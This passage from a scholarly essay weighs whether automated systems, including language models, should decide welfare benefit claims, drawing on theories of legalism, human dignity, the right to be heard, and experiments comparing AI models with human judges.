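An agency could apply all of this to the late report at little cost. The form would have a box for anything else the claimant wanted to say, and a report that used the box would no longer be processed automatically. The letter would state the test the program applied and name the office responsible for it. The benefit would continue for, say, three weeks after the letter, so that claimant A could reply from hospital. An official could reverse the result and order a change to the program, and the system would keep records that a tribunal could inspect.

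When a decision is favourable, a built-in pause only delays the benefit, as it would for a widow waiting for a survivor's pension. The American software for survivors' payments avoids this problem by leaving refusals to staff, which is roughly in line with Diver's approach.

These remedies require a way out of the program and a person or system that can read what the claimant wrote, but they don't require an official to take every decision. Diver's argument is therefore strong against software that offers no such exit, but it gives less support to those who want a human in charge from the start.

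### Whether code is to blame

Legalism is older than computers. The political theorist Judith Shklar criticised it in 1964, and many people have met a clerk who won't look beyond the form. Diver replies that code takes legalism further. Such a clerk is still able to think about the case, and a supervisor or a court can tell her to. In many legal systems, an agency acts unlawfully if it refuses to consider exceptions. An online form replaces the clerk, so there is no one at that stage who can be told to consider one.

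This reply is fair, but it assumes that officials use the hermeneutic gap well. A clerk can also use her freedom to ignore a doctor's letter. Diver's theory can't settle whether claimant A would have done better on a paper form, because that depends on how often clerks read the margins and what they did about what they read.

Writing a rule in code can also improve it. A programmer coding the 30-day rule has to know whether the count starts on the day of the move or the day after, and whether a report counts when the claimant sends it or when the agency receives it. The regulation may not cover these points. The answer to either question could decide the case of a woman who reported on day 31, and clerks may have been giving different answers for years. If the questions come up while the regulation is still a draft, its drafters can settle them openly.

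This is one of the attractions of Rules as Code, a movement that wants governments to publish rules in a form computers can process. Its supporters suggest drafting the code and the text together so that each can improve the other, and some of them do not want to automate decisions. Diver accepts that this kind of coding can strengthen legal protection. Problems arise when a contractor finds the gap after the regulation is in force and guesses how to fill it.

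Appeals are another answer to Diver. If a tribunal can reconsider claimant A's case with her hospital records in front of it, the gap still exists, but at a later stage. This helps, but she has to appeal while ill and without her payments, and an official who read the margin of her form would have spared her the appeal. An agency could narrow the difference by continuing to pay her until the tribunal decides, which would be a version of Diver's delay.

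The most serious difficulty for computational legalism is that the technology has changed, and most of what Diver says about ruleishness describes coded rules. A language model can relate the words "good cause" to an excuse that no field covers. In that sense it interprets text, and an agency could use one to process what claimant A writes in a free-text box. Most of the other features still apply, since language models are opaque, fast, potentially pervasive and usually private products. But the system may become changeable rather than immutable if the supplier replaces the model without the agency knowing what has changed.

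A machine that can interpret may still do so legalistically, and that is a question for experiments.

### Language models as judges

Posner and Saran took their case from the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who had given it to 31 American federal judges and later to 91 law students. In the case, a general has supplied an army that committed war crimes, and a trial court has convicted him of aiding and abetting them. He appeals, arguing that he never specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Half of the participants received a precedent requiring specific direction, which supports reversing the conviction. The other half received one holding that it isn't required, which supports upholding the conviction. The case also varied in details about the general that had no bearing on the legal question. In one version he regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation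 after the war, and in the other he showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal.

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same task 100 times, 25 for each combination. The model could not take in the whole file, so it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. The shares that upheld the conviction were roughly these:

| | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports the conviction | 65% | 92% | 98% |
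| Precedent supports reversal | 86% | 60% | 76% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 56% | 77% | 90% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 93% | 77% | 84% |

The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant, and precedent, if anything, made them less likely to rule the way it supported. The students and GPT-4o responded to precedent and showed no significant effect of sympathy. The groups differed most when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction 25 times out of 25, while most of the judges reversed it. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, Posner and Saran concluded that the model was "a formalist judge, not a human judge". Formalists decide by legal materials alone, while realists also give weight to policy, morality or the person they are judging.

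Posner and Saran had difficulty changing how GPT-4o judged. When they told it that real judges take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's good works but set them aside. They also gave it Fuller's story about trapped cave explorers who kill and eat one of their party, in which five fictional judges reach conflicting decisions. GPT-4o reasonably predicted that these judges would also disagree about the war crimes case. But when Posner and Saran told it to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide the case itself, it upheld the conviction every time.

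These results are less clear than the label "formalist" suggests. GPT-4o upheld about three-quarters of the convictions even when precedent favoured reversal, so it may simply tend to agree with the lower court. Only about ten judges decided the version that produced the sharpest contrast, and three of the 31 gave reasons that contradicted their own decision, probably by mistake. Some newer models did respond to sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o's summaries may have removed the subtle cues, but the model received the full agreed facts and briefs, which contained those cues.

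A follow-up experiment by the legal scholars Daniel Klerman and Spamann used a more ordinary case. They asked 61 federal judges whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident that left a woman with $750,000 in damages for pain and similar harms. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law did not. Some judges sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. Others sat in South Dakota, which has a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which person deserved more sympathy.

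Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the case 200 times. By the experimenters' definition of the correct answer, the judges followed the law 52 percent of the time and GPT-5 every time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. The cap seems to have influenced the judges. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 percent, and they avoided it more under South Dakota's standard than under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran suspect that many of them thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman her full damages, and that the vaguer standard made it easier to justify avoiding the cap.

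Other models varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the law in 92 percent of runs, and two Llama models avoided the cap somewhat as the judges had. GPT-4.1's choice matched the law in 50 percent of runs, but it wasn't following the rule, because it always chose the state where both people lived, even in Wyoming, where the rule forbids it.

Posner and Saran doubt that the judges were always wrong. They think South Dakota's standard, which lists several considerations, leaves room to choose the place of the accident. One judge did so because the car rental, the hospital treatment and much else had happened in Kansas. If that was a lawful answer, the 52 percent understates how well the judges did. GPT-5 never reached the other result in 100 runs, even though the standard was open-ended. Its answer may reflect the better view of the law, but it may also have followed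 the strongest hint in the materials and treated a standard as a rule. It would be legalistic to apply "good cause" that way.

Posner thinks the comparison with students counts against the machines. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked in an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The argument is weaker than it sounds. Students lack many things that judges have, so they could be unfit to judge for reasons other than following precedent too closely. In the war crimes case, the law required judges to ignore whether the defendant was likeable, and most claimants would want a benefits office to do the same.

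Formalism in this sense also differs somewhat from legalism. A formalist reads all of the relevant law, including the excuse for good cause, so claimant A should do well before a formalist who knows about the hospital. Claimant C, whose income never changed, would be a better test, because stopping her benefit looks odd only to a decider that considers the rule's purpose. Neither experiment varied how well a rule's purpose fitted the facts. The closest either came was the damages cap, where the judges and a few of the weaker models hesitated but the two strongest models did not.

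## Human dignity and being decided about by a machine

Even if a machine read the whole regulation and took account of its purpose, some claimants would still feel that the state had wronged them by leaving their case to the machine. People who share that feeling usually explain it by appealing to human dignity, a term that covers several ideas. Immanuel Kant used it for a worth that every person has and that nobody may trade against other goods. Other philosophers connect it with the recognition people get from one another, and Waldron uses it for a high legal rank that now belongs to everyone. On any of these accounts, getting from "persons have dignity" to "a machine may not decide alone" requires a further premise.

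### Never merely a means

Kant's rule is to treat humanity, in oneself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" leaves room for some uses of other people. A claimant who posts her form uses the postman as a means of getting it to the agency, but she does him no wrong, because he chose the job for purposes of his own. The rule forbids using people in ways that ignore their own purposes.

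German constitutional lawyers turned this into the object formula, which the legal scholar Günter Dürig set out in the 1950s. Under the formula, the state violates a person's dignity when it reduces her to a mere object. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the American law professor Huq, cites its best-known application, a 2006 ruling by the German Constitutional Court. The court struck down a law that would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked plane, because people would have been "treated as objects and at the same time deprived of their rights".

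The argument against machines then goes like this:

1. The state must never treat a person as a mere object.
2. If a machine alone decides about a person, the state treats her as a mere object.
3. So the state must not let a machine alone decide about a person.

Hardly anyone in this debate would deny the first premise, so the argument depends on the second, which is difficult to defend as it stands. The hijacked plane case does not support it. Under the German law, the defence minister would have given the order, and having a human decide would not have helped the passengers. They were objects because of what the state proposed to do to them. It is also hard to see how the state treats a widow as a thing when a program grants her pension overnight. The court itself warned against taking the formula too literally in a 1970 judgment on wiretapping. It said that the formula can only indicate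 a direction, since people are often objects of the law in the sense that they must obey it whatever their interests.

A narrower version is more convincing. People, unlike objects, have reasons of their own, so perhaps the state treats someone as an object when nothing she could say would make any difference. This describes claimant A, who was in hospital and found no field on the form for saying so. But it also describes a claimant whose letters a clerk throws away unread, and it no longer describes claimant A if the agency adds a free-text box and a language model that acts on what she writes. A Kantian could reply that a reason only counts if somebody understands it. But this is close to Tasioulas's claim that respect for a person who reasons calls for a decider who also reasons, and for anyone who doubts that claim, the object formula adds no reason to accept it.

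### Recognition by another person

The reply that somebody has to understand suggests a different idea of dignity. The German philosopher Axel Honneth argues that people come to respect themselves through the recognition of others, and that they can be injured when it is withheld. *Right to a Human Decision?*, a doctoral project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, examines whether constitutional and human rights law protects such a right. It considers Honneth's theory as one of two possible grounds for the right. The other is John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who understands no Chinese answers questions in the language by following a rulebook.

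In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley bases a similar view on the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights. Lefley reads dignity as including protection from dehumanisation, and argues that an AI judge would threaten that protection by leaving people without human judgment or empathy. Sales makes a related point about government decisions. An official can acknowledge what a claimant has been through, and Sales thinks this has value beyond any information the official gains.

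Here the premises are different:

1. A person's dignity requires that others recognise her as a person.
2. Only a person can give that recognition.
3. The state owes a claimant recognition in the act of deciding her case.
4. So the state must not leave the decision to a machine alone.

The second premise is fairly safe. If a program writes and sends a letter of condolence, the bereaved cannot learn from it whether anyone is sorry, and a better program would not change that. The argument would therefore still hold after a good deal of technical progress, unless the machines turned out to be persons.

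The third premise is harder to accept. In Honneth's theory, people also get recognition by holding the same legal rights as everyone else. A widow who receives her pension because the law entitles her to it is recognized in this way, even if no official thought about her. She probably looks for more personal recognition from her friends and family, who can provide it better than a benefits office can.

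The premise is more plausible for decisions that seriously harm someone than for decisions to grant a benefit. When the agency stops the benefit a woman lives on, it does her serious harm, and there is something disturbing about an institution doing this without any human being knowing. A grant that nobody notices doesn't raise the same concern. On this view, officials should make the serious adverse decisions, and they should know whom they are deciding about, because a claimant gets no more recognition from an official who sees only two dates and a confirm button than from a fully automated decision.

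### A high rank for everyone

*Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (Waldron, 2009) begins with law instead of moral philosophy. Dignity used to go with rank, so a king's dignity differed from a bishop's. In 1606 an English court considered whether the Earl of Lincoln could sue a man who had called him "a base earl, and a paltry lord". Two of the judges thought he could, because the words touched his honour, although a commoner could not have sued over such an insult. Waldron suggests that modern law has kept the high rank and given it to everyone. Laws against hate speech, for instance, offer ordinary people a version of the protection the earl claimed.

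A parliament could repeal some of these laws. Waldron is more interested in the respect for dignity he finds in the way law normally works, which is also the theme of his later article *How Law Protects Dignity* (2012). People usually learn what a rule requires and apply it to themselves, with no official present. Waldron contrasts this with herding cattle with a prod. People need even more judgment to apply standards, since a driver who has to choose a "reasonable speed" in fog is doing a little of a judge's work. If an official does have to apply a rule to someone, that person gets a hearing because, unlike "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house", she has a point of view.

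This becomes an argument against machines only with the added claim that a machine cannot treat a person as someone who governs herself and has a point of view. The first half of that claim is mostly false. A woman who writes the 30-day deadline in her diary is applying the rule to herself, whether a person or a program later checks the date. Software gets in the way only if it leaves her nothing to apply, like the ebook that deletes itself before its borrower can return it. An agency could also replace the words "good cause" with a drop-down menu of six excuses. Claimant B would then look for a matching entry instead of asking herself whether nursing a dying parent was reason enough. But an official with a printed list of the same six excuses would do her the same disservice. The second half of the claim, about her point of view, depends on whether a machine can listen to her at a hearing.

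Until 1948, English peers accused of a felony had the privilege of trial by other peers. If everyone now holds a noble's rank, perhaps everyone can insist on judgment by an equal, which a machine cannot be because it has no rank.

### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, make a related democratic argument. The usual defence of human judgment is that people catch disastrous errors that machines miss. They expect this defence to weaken as the technology improves, and they want one that doesn't depend on outcomes. They propose that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should be open to the effects of such decisions, so that judge and judged could in some meaningful sense change places. They call this role-reversibility, and on their account the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it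 has robot defendants. A judge who could change places with the defendant will look at them and think "there but for the grace of god", and they believe this makes judgment a form of self-rule.

Their main example is the criminal jury, which suits the argument very well. The state picks twelve people from the population to judge a neighbour and then sends them home, and any of them could be on trial the following year. A benefits official, by contrast, has a permanent, salaried post and decides benefit claims every working day, while claimants never decide hers. She could become disabled and have to claim the benefit herself, and that possibility might well affect how she treats claimants. But for most officials the possibility is remote on most days, and their work gives them knowledge of the system that an ordinary claimant will never have.

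In some offices, the official and the applicant cannot trade places. An official who decides visa applications is usually a citizen of the country that issues the visas, so she will never need one. Role-reversibility therefore does nothing for the foreign applicant, whereas Tasioulas's reciprocity, which rests on shared standards, was meant to include that applicant. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that this is a reason to change who decides, for example by giving hard benefit cases to panels drawn by lot, or by hiring officials who have lived on benefits. But those proposals concern the choice of officials, and existing benefits offices would fail the role-reversibility test almost as clearly as a machine.

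Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes a different criticism, which is that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves further ends. If AI judges can achieve those ends by other means, it may matter only while judges are human. One such end is presumably to stop a ruling group from imposing on others what it would never accept itself, but a machine belongs to no such group and gains nothing by being harsh.

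But the minister who chooses the deadline and the contractor who builds the form may still belong to one. If neither they nor anyone they know will ever depend on the benefit, automation has only moved the problem that worries Brennan-Marquez and Henderson from the official at the desk to people the claimant never meets. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have since written, in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), that the possibility of changing places matters because it makes room for mercy, which they think nobody can automate.

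### Prediction and the freedom to do otherwise

Another objection, made by Sales, is that models which treat past behaviour as the best predictor of future behaviour take no account of people's "capacity to break free of past habits", and so fail to respect them as moral agents. British examples in the same lecture include a Home Office tool that gave visa applications a risk rating and an algorithm that selected claims for universal credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, for officials to investigate.

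Many programs avoid this objection. A program that counts days predicts nothing, and a system that gives claimant B a 34 percent chance of being excused predicts what officials would do. But suppose the agency forgives a late report only if a system estimates that the claimant is likely to meet the next deadline. Claimant D forgot once. People with her age, address and record often forget again, so the system turns her down. She has since set a reminder on her phone, but the data don't show it. Huq mentions a similar public worry that scores predicting child abuse may miss a parent's efforts to change.

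Huq, drawing on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, gives the usual reply that officials generalise too. An official accepts claimant A's letter from the hospital because such letters are normally genuine, and one who doubts claimant D is probably thinking of other people who said they forgot. The 30-day deadline also rests on a generalisation about how long people need to report a move. So treating someone as an individual cannot mean avoiding generalisations. Huq borrows a more workable definition from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, under which a decider treats someone as an individual by using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. By that standard, a system that uses forty facts about claimant D may treat her more as an individual than an official who uses two.

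A prediction also doesn't have to deny anyone's freedom. A forecast that seven in ten such claimants will be late again allows for the three who won't be, and doesn't imply that the other seven had no choice. If claimant D has been wronged, it is because the agency has penalized her for a failure that has not happened and may never happen. An official who acts on a hunch about her does the same. The difference is that she can tell an official about the reminder on her phone, and the official may believe her.

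Huq finds the objection stronger when a decision concerns the past. Suppose a laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, assumes that the screen is blue now, and a friend walking past sees that it is. Both are probably right, but only the friend's belief depends on the screen's actual colour. If the screen had been another colour, she would have seen that, while the owner would still have believed it was blue.

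Suppose the agency accuses claimant C of hiding a rise in income because nine-tenths of late reporters with her profile had hidden one. It would have accused her whether or not her income had risen, so honesty could not have protected her. Penalties imposed on this basis do not deter anybody. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's concern and gives the individual no ground for complaint. This reply seems too quick, because Waldron counts applying the law to her own conduct as part of her dignity, and she has lost much of the point of doing so if keeping the rule does nothing to protect her. Her complaint is serious, but it is about the kind of evidence the agency used. She could make the same complaint against an official who reasoned that late reporters usually have something to hide, but not against a program that checked her bank statements. Huq also points out that a machine can use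 evidence about the individual and that an official may rely on statistics.

### Whether an official is better for a claimant's dignity

Huq has two objections to appeals to dignity. The first is that the word is too vague to settle anything. Huq quotes Schopenhauer's description of it as "the shibboleth of all the perplexed and empty-headed moralists", and mentions a 2011 survey that found the justices of the US Supreme Court using it in five different senses. Waldron recounts, with some irritation, that Canada's Supreme Court stopped using dignity as the test in its discrimination law in 2008 because the idea was "confusing and difficult to apply".

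Huq accepts that dignity can be useful once a fuller theory has given it content. He considers Waldron's theory but thinks its concern with social ranking has no obvious bearing on algorithms. That is true of the earl and his insult, but less true of Waldron's account of how law treats the people it governs, which bears directly on how an agency should deal with claimant A.

Still, the objection matters in practice because several laws, including the EU's data protection regulation, already require human involvement in certain automated decisions. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law notes that legal scholars have no consistent account of the interest these laws protect, and that without one nobody can reliably tell when human judgment is missing or what a person should do to supply it. If the interest is in having a claimant's reasons count, a good appeal form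 might be enough. If it is in recognition, an official has to think about her in particular. If it is in role-reversibility, that official should be someone who might one day need the benefit. The claim that dignity requires a human decision is therefore a weak argument until the speaker specifies which interest is meant.

The second objection is that an official may do more harm to a claimant's dignity than a machine would. Huq writes that in a mass system, a person may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who judges her in a few minutes and might simply dislike her. Other people may overhear. People who receive welfare already live with stigma, and Huq suggests that they might find an algorithm easier to deal with. He cites Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged".

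Suppose claimant A was in hospital for a bowel disease that had left her incontinent, and she has told only her sister. The agency lets her explain the late report either to an official at a counter or by typing into a program that will decide the matter at once, and she chooses the program without hesitation. It would be strange to tell her that she has given up her dignity. Waldron's own account helps explain her choice. He connects dignity with bearing, which means presenting oneself with self-possession and not having to appear abject or pitiable, and she would find that difficult at the counter.

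A defender of human officials can reply that although Claimant A doesn't want to describe her illness to a stranger's face, she may still want a human being to be responsible for the result. The agency could arrange both by having a program take the details, check them with the hospital and tell the official only that she was an inpatient until day 29. Her choice also depends on her expecting to win. If the program refused her, she might well want a person to look at the case, even if that was embarrassing.

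The comparison with Woebot is also weaker than it looks. A therapy chatbot cannot stop anyone's income, and people may feel less relaxed with a program that can. They may also be wrong to feel that nobody is judging them. An official could forget by the evening what claimant A says at a counter, but what she types stays on her file, where a fraud investigator might read it two years later.

The defender can add that a contemptuous official is doing her job badly, and that the claimant can complain about her. This is true, but it is little comfort to someone who has just been humiliated and still needs the money. Huq is right that we should not assume dignity favours the official, but his own claim also depends on facts about how claimants experience each kind of decision, which he does not supply. He also suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker may be a habit of the present generation,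 and that what now seems dehumanising will seem ordinary to its children. That may happen, but it would not show that the wish was mistaken, because people have got used to many things that were bad for them.

The defender's best position is to let claimant A choose between the program and an official. An agency that offers both respects her wish for privacy and also provides for another claimant who wants to explain herself to a person. Offering only the program would respect A's wish but fail the other claimant, while requiring A to see an official would disregard her wish.

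## Being heard by someone who can listen

Claimant A first needs a chance to explain herself, whether she would rather do it at a counter or to a program. Under what lawyers call the right to be heard, an agency should tell someone what it plans to do and let her answer before it decides against her. In the United States this right is part of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. According to *Technological Due Process*, an article by the law professor Danielle Citron, due process requires agencies to give people "notice and an opportunity to be heard". The program that handles the late report gives claimant A neither, because her letter arrives after the benefit has stopped.

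The right to be heard has two justifications. One is that the claimant knows things the agency doesn't, so hearing her makes a correct decision more likely. The other is that respect for a person who has to live with a decision requires giving her some part in it, even if nothing she says changes the result. An official who hears a claimant out usually serves both purposes, so ordinary cases don't require separating them. The difference matters when a machine could replace the official. A machine that collects and uses facts as well as an official does can serve the first purpose, but whether a hearing shows respect may depend on who does the hearing.

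### What the courts have required

New York City used to let welfare recipients object in writing before it stopped their payments, but held a full hearing only afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that the city had to hear recipients in person first. Its reasons were mostly practical. People with no other income could not support themselves during a long appeal. Many could not write well enough to make their case in a letter, and in writing they could not respond to whatever seemed to be troubling the official.

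Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court refused to extend this ruling to disability benefits. The agency had stopped George Eldridge's benefit based on a questionnaire and his doctors' reports, and offered him a hearing only later. The Court set out a test that American courts still use. They weigh what the person stands to lose, how far a further safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. Eldridge lost, partly because his benefit did not depend on poverty and partly because the Court thought medical reports were a better basis for deciding most such cases than a conversation. According to the dissent, his family had by then lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

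This test doesn't take respect into account. Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, complained in the same year that the Court "views the sole purpose of procedural protections as enhancing accuracy". Under his alternative, the dignitary theory, a procedure's effect on the people who go through it also matters. People feel a need to explain and justify what they have done, and in a passage that Huq quotes, Mashaw wrote that "the loss of the opportunity to do so denies our self-worth". On this view, Eldridge could have had a complaint even if a hearing would have ended the same way. But people feel many needs, and the state can't owe them the satisfaction of each one. Somebody might feel a need to be heard by the minister in person, for example. Anyone who defends a dignitary theory therefore has to explain which of these needs give rise to a claim, and whether the need for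 a human listener is among them.

The UK Supreme Court came closer to Mashaw's view in *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013). It held that the Parole Board had unfairly refused oral hearings to three prisoners. One had gone back to prison after his release on licence, and the other two had served the minimum part of sentences with no fixed end. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment Osborn v Parole Board*, the board may have to hold a hearing where important facts are in dispute, or where a prisoner can put his views across effectively only face to face. The hearing helps the board decide, and it also lets the prisoner take part in a procedure that matters a great deal to him.

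The Parole Board's *Practice Guidance for Referring Cases to Oral Hearings* (2013) told members that they might previously have refused a hearing that would not have materially affected the outcome, but that whether to hold one was now "purely a question of fairness to the prisoner". Lord Reed, who wrote the judgment that led to this change, relied on Waldron's argument that a hearing respects a person's point of view. He also thought that officials who listen to people with something relevant to say are more likely to apply the law as it stands, which Fuller called congruence.

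*Osborn* is good authority for the claim that respect matters separately from accuracy. It is less helpful on machines, because the board's members were human and nobody asked whether anything other than a person could have heard the prisoners.

### What listening involves

Listening to someone means taking in what she says, being open to changing one's mind because of it, and acknowledging what she has been through. A person can do some of these things without the others. A court stenographer takes in every word but has no influence on the result. A judge may change her mind because of an argument without acknowledging the person making it, and a friend can acknowledge someone's grief when there is nothing to decide.

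Claimant B missed the deadline while nursing a dying parent. Her case is a good test because she has more to say than most claimants. An online form records only answers to its set questions. If it asks whether she was in hospital, she can only answer no. She can affect the result under the coded rules only through her answers, and she cannot object that the form asks the wrong question. An automatic message thanking her for her submission would not show her any sympathy.

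A machine-learning system trained on old late reports may do somewhat better. If staff recorded the reason for each delay, the system may use "caring for a relative" as an input, which may raise its estimate of her chances. But it receives only that category, not the fact that for weeks she was the only person who could give her father his morphine, unless somebody made that a variable. If she argues that officials have always been too strict with carers, her argument cannot enter the calculation.

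An agency can use a language model to process her whole letter, ask whether anyone else could have looked after her father, and follow up on her answer. This gives her some of the flexibility that the Court in *Goldberg* said letters lack. The agency can also test how open the model is to what she wrote by running her file with and without the letter, or with one sentence changed, and comparing the decisions. It can't run this test on an official, who can't forget the letter and decide again.

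However, a decision may change for bad reasons. The AI judges in Suttle's experiment often favoured whichever side had the stronger advocate. A model that gives way to any well-written letter is also a poor listener, though in a different way from a clerk who never gives way.

The model can also write an acknowledgement, probably a more graceful one than most officials would. But it may not be acknowledging anything if that requires someone who understands what it is to lose a parent. If it does require this, which is a premise of the argument from recognition, then acknowledgement is the part of listening in which a person is hardest to replace. An official can listen in all these ways but may not do so, and if she typed the refusal before claimant B sat down, the conversation is a formality.

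### Being heard by a fellow human

Sales values an official's acknowledgement of what a claimant has been through, and here he draws on Karen Yeung, a legal scholar who writes about the regulation of technology. He thinks an oral hearing is valuable mainly because it lets people offer their own views, but he also values "the subjective experience of being listened to by a fellow human being".

The word "subjective" makes this claim harder to defend than it needs to be. Suppose claimant B telephones the agency, talks to a patient voice for twenty minutes and hangs up feeling that somebody understood her. A week later she learns that the voice was a program. Most people in her position would feel cheated, although she would have lost nothing if only the experience mattered. Part of the reason is the deception, which the agency could avoid by telling her at the start. But she may also mind that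 nobody knew about her father's last weeks when she thought somebody did.

So the better claim is that being listened to matters, not merely feeling listened to. This counts against the program, but also against an official who nods without paying attention. Sales and Yeung speak of an opportunity to empathise, and an agency that gives its staff six minutes per claimant has largely removed that opportunity.

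### Automating the decision and keeping the contact

In The Regulatory Review's *Building Empathy Into an Automated State*, the American law professor Cary Coglianese proposes that courts recognise a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision. If automated decisions become more accurate and less biased than officials' decisions, he argues, a right to a human decision would make the public put up with all the flaws of human judgment to keep one of its virtues, empathy. Under his proposal, programs could decide cases, but where a decision seriously affected someone's well-being, the agency would have to let them talk to a person who listened and expressed concern.

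Coglianese accepts that this would require changing American law. A program that reduces errors and saves money should easily pass the *Mathews* test, in which listening and care count for almost nothing.

The proposal is more attractive if the conversation takes place before the decision. Suppose the program refuses claimant B, and an official then rings to say how sorry she is about B's father and that she can't change anything. She has understood and acknowledged what B said, but she could never have acted on it. Some claimants would be grateful for the call, and others would have preferred a letter. If the official instead talks to B before the decision, writes down what she learns and passes it to a language model that could decide either way, B has had something much closer to a hearing.

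That arrangement has precedent. The US Supreme Court said in 1936 that "the one who decides must hear", but the same judgment allowed assistants to take the evidence and sift it for the person deciding. Agencies have long separated listening from deciding. Claimant B might still object that the one person who understood her had no say in the result. A right to empathy would also be hard to enforce, because a court that orders an agency to provide a conversation can't make anyone care.

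### The case of Catherine Taylor

Huq illustrates the factual justification with a well-known example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, applied for federal housing assistance but did not get it, because an automated background check that collected data from the web confused her with someone else and flagged her. The mistake came to light only because "one conscientious human being," in O'Neil's phrase, looked into the result.

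The official contributed a willingness to doubt the record. Taylor could have told a language model that the program had the wrong woman, and the model could have compared her papers with the record behind the flag. Whether it would then have dismissed the flag depends on how the agency had configured it. If an agency treats its database as beyond question, it is pointless to tell either a program or a clerk "that isn't me".

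Huq does not dispute that the program treated Catherine Taylor badly, but he warns against designing a right around her, because everyone else the program refuses will have the same right. The undeserving ones, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, will appeal too, some with false stories. The official has no easy way to tell them from the Catherines, so some Elizabeths will win and some Catherines will lose. Wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the strength of their case, and an undeserving winner may take money that could have gone to somebody in need. Adding a human review could therefore increase the total number of mistakes.

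This is a fair warning about a drawback of hearings, but someone like Elizabeth can lie to a language model as well as to an official, so the objection counts against hearings in general as much as against having a human conduct them. How often officials believe the wrong person is a factual question, and the answer probably varies with the kind of claim, since it is usually easier to check whether a record belongs to a particular woman than whether someone forgot a deadline.

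Huq adds that much of the law consists of rules with a closed list of relevant facts. Under such a rule, a claimant's unexpected reasons make no difference, so a listener has nothing to do. He is right about claimant D, since the regulation makes no exception for forgetting. But a closed list did not help Taylor, because the program had the wrong facts about her. The "good cause" standard has no closed list, although Huq thinks an agency that applies such a standard thousands of times may in effect create one.

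### Whether people have an interest in taking part

Huq is also sceptical of the argument from respect. He uses the weight the law already gives to personal participation as a rough guide to how much it deserves, and notes that governments often change people's rights without hearing from them individually. In 1915, for example, the US Supreme Court held that property owners in Denver had no constitutional right to a hearing on an order that raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40 percent. If it were always disrespectful to affect someone seriously without listening to her, much ordinary legislation would be disrespectful.

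But the other half of this doctrine helps the claimant. Seven years earlier, the same Court had required Denver to hear landowners before charging them individually for paving a street. The paving charge depended on facts about particular owners, while the change in valuation applied to everybody. This is close to the distinction between administrative decisions and general rules, and it puts the woman with the late report in the same position as the landowners. Huq himself accepts that some welfare decisions belong in that category.

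Huq also examines the criminal trial, where American law protects participation most clearly. A defendant may represent himself, but most exercise their right to participate by choosing a lawyer to speak for them. Huq infers that the law protects the choice of a representative and gives little weight to personal involvement for its own sake. The example shows that people can participate through someone else, but the lawyer still addresses a judge or jury, so it has little bearing on whether the listener has to be human.

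That leaves the wish for a human listener as such, which Huq suspects may pass. For now, he suggests, it might seem "little more than an aesthetic preference" about how people deal with the state. But while people have that preference, it can be a good reason for an agency to keep its counters open. Satisfying it may also have a practical benefit, since research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links the chance to be heard by an official with greater willingness to obey the law afterwards. Huq notes, however, that other researchers have recently challenged this evidence.

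### Experiments on perceived fairness

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether people think a hearing before a machine is worth having. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man who asked for a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and was always refused. They randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether the man got a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy or hard to follow. The story described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

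The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing added 0.30 points and understandable reasoning added 0.31. In a second study, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points, and a hearing and understandable reasoning had similar benefits. A hearing raised ratings of the algorithm and the human by about the same amount, within the margin of error. In the second study, an algorithm that offered both a hearing and understandable reasoning received about the same fairness rating as a human who offered neither.

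Chen and colleagues also estimated the causes of the gap. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for about 29 percent of it, and doubts about its thoroughness for 27 percent. Whether the decider understood John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and whether John had a chance to voice his arguments for only 2 percent. If these estimates are right, people rate machines lower largely because they expect them to make mistakes, and better machines could close much of the gap. But the estimates rest on strong assumptions that can't be checked with these data. Participants were also rating John's treatment rather than their own, and a person who had been refused bail might care more about who had listened. Most people had not yet talked with a language model when the experiments took place, so the answers may be different now.

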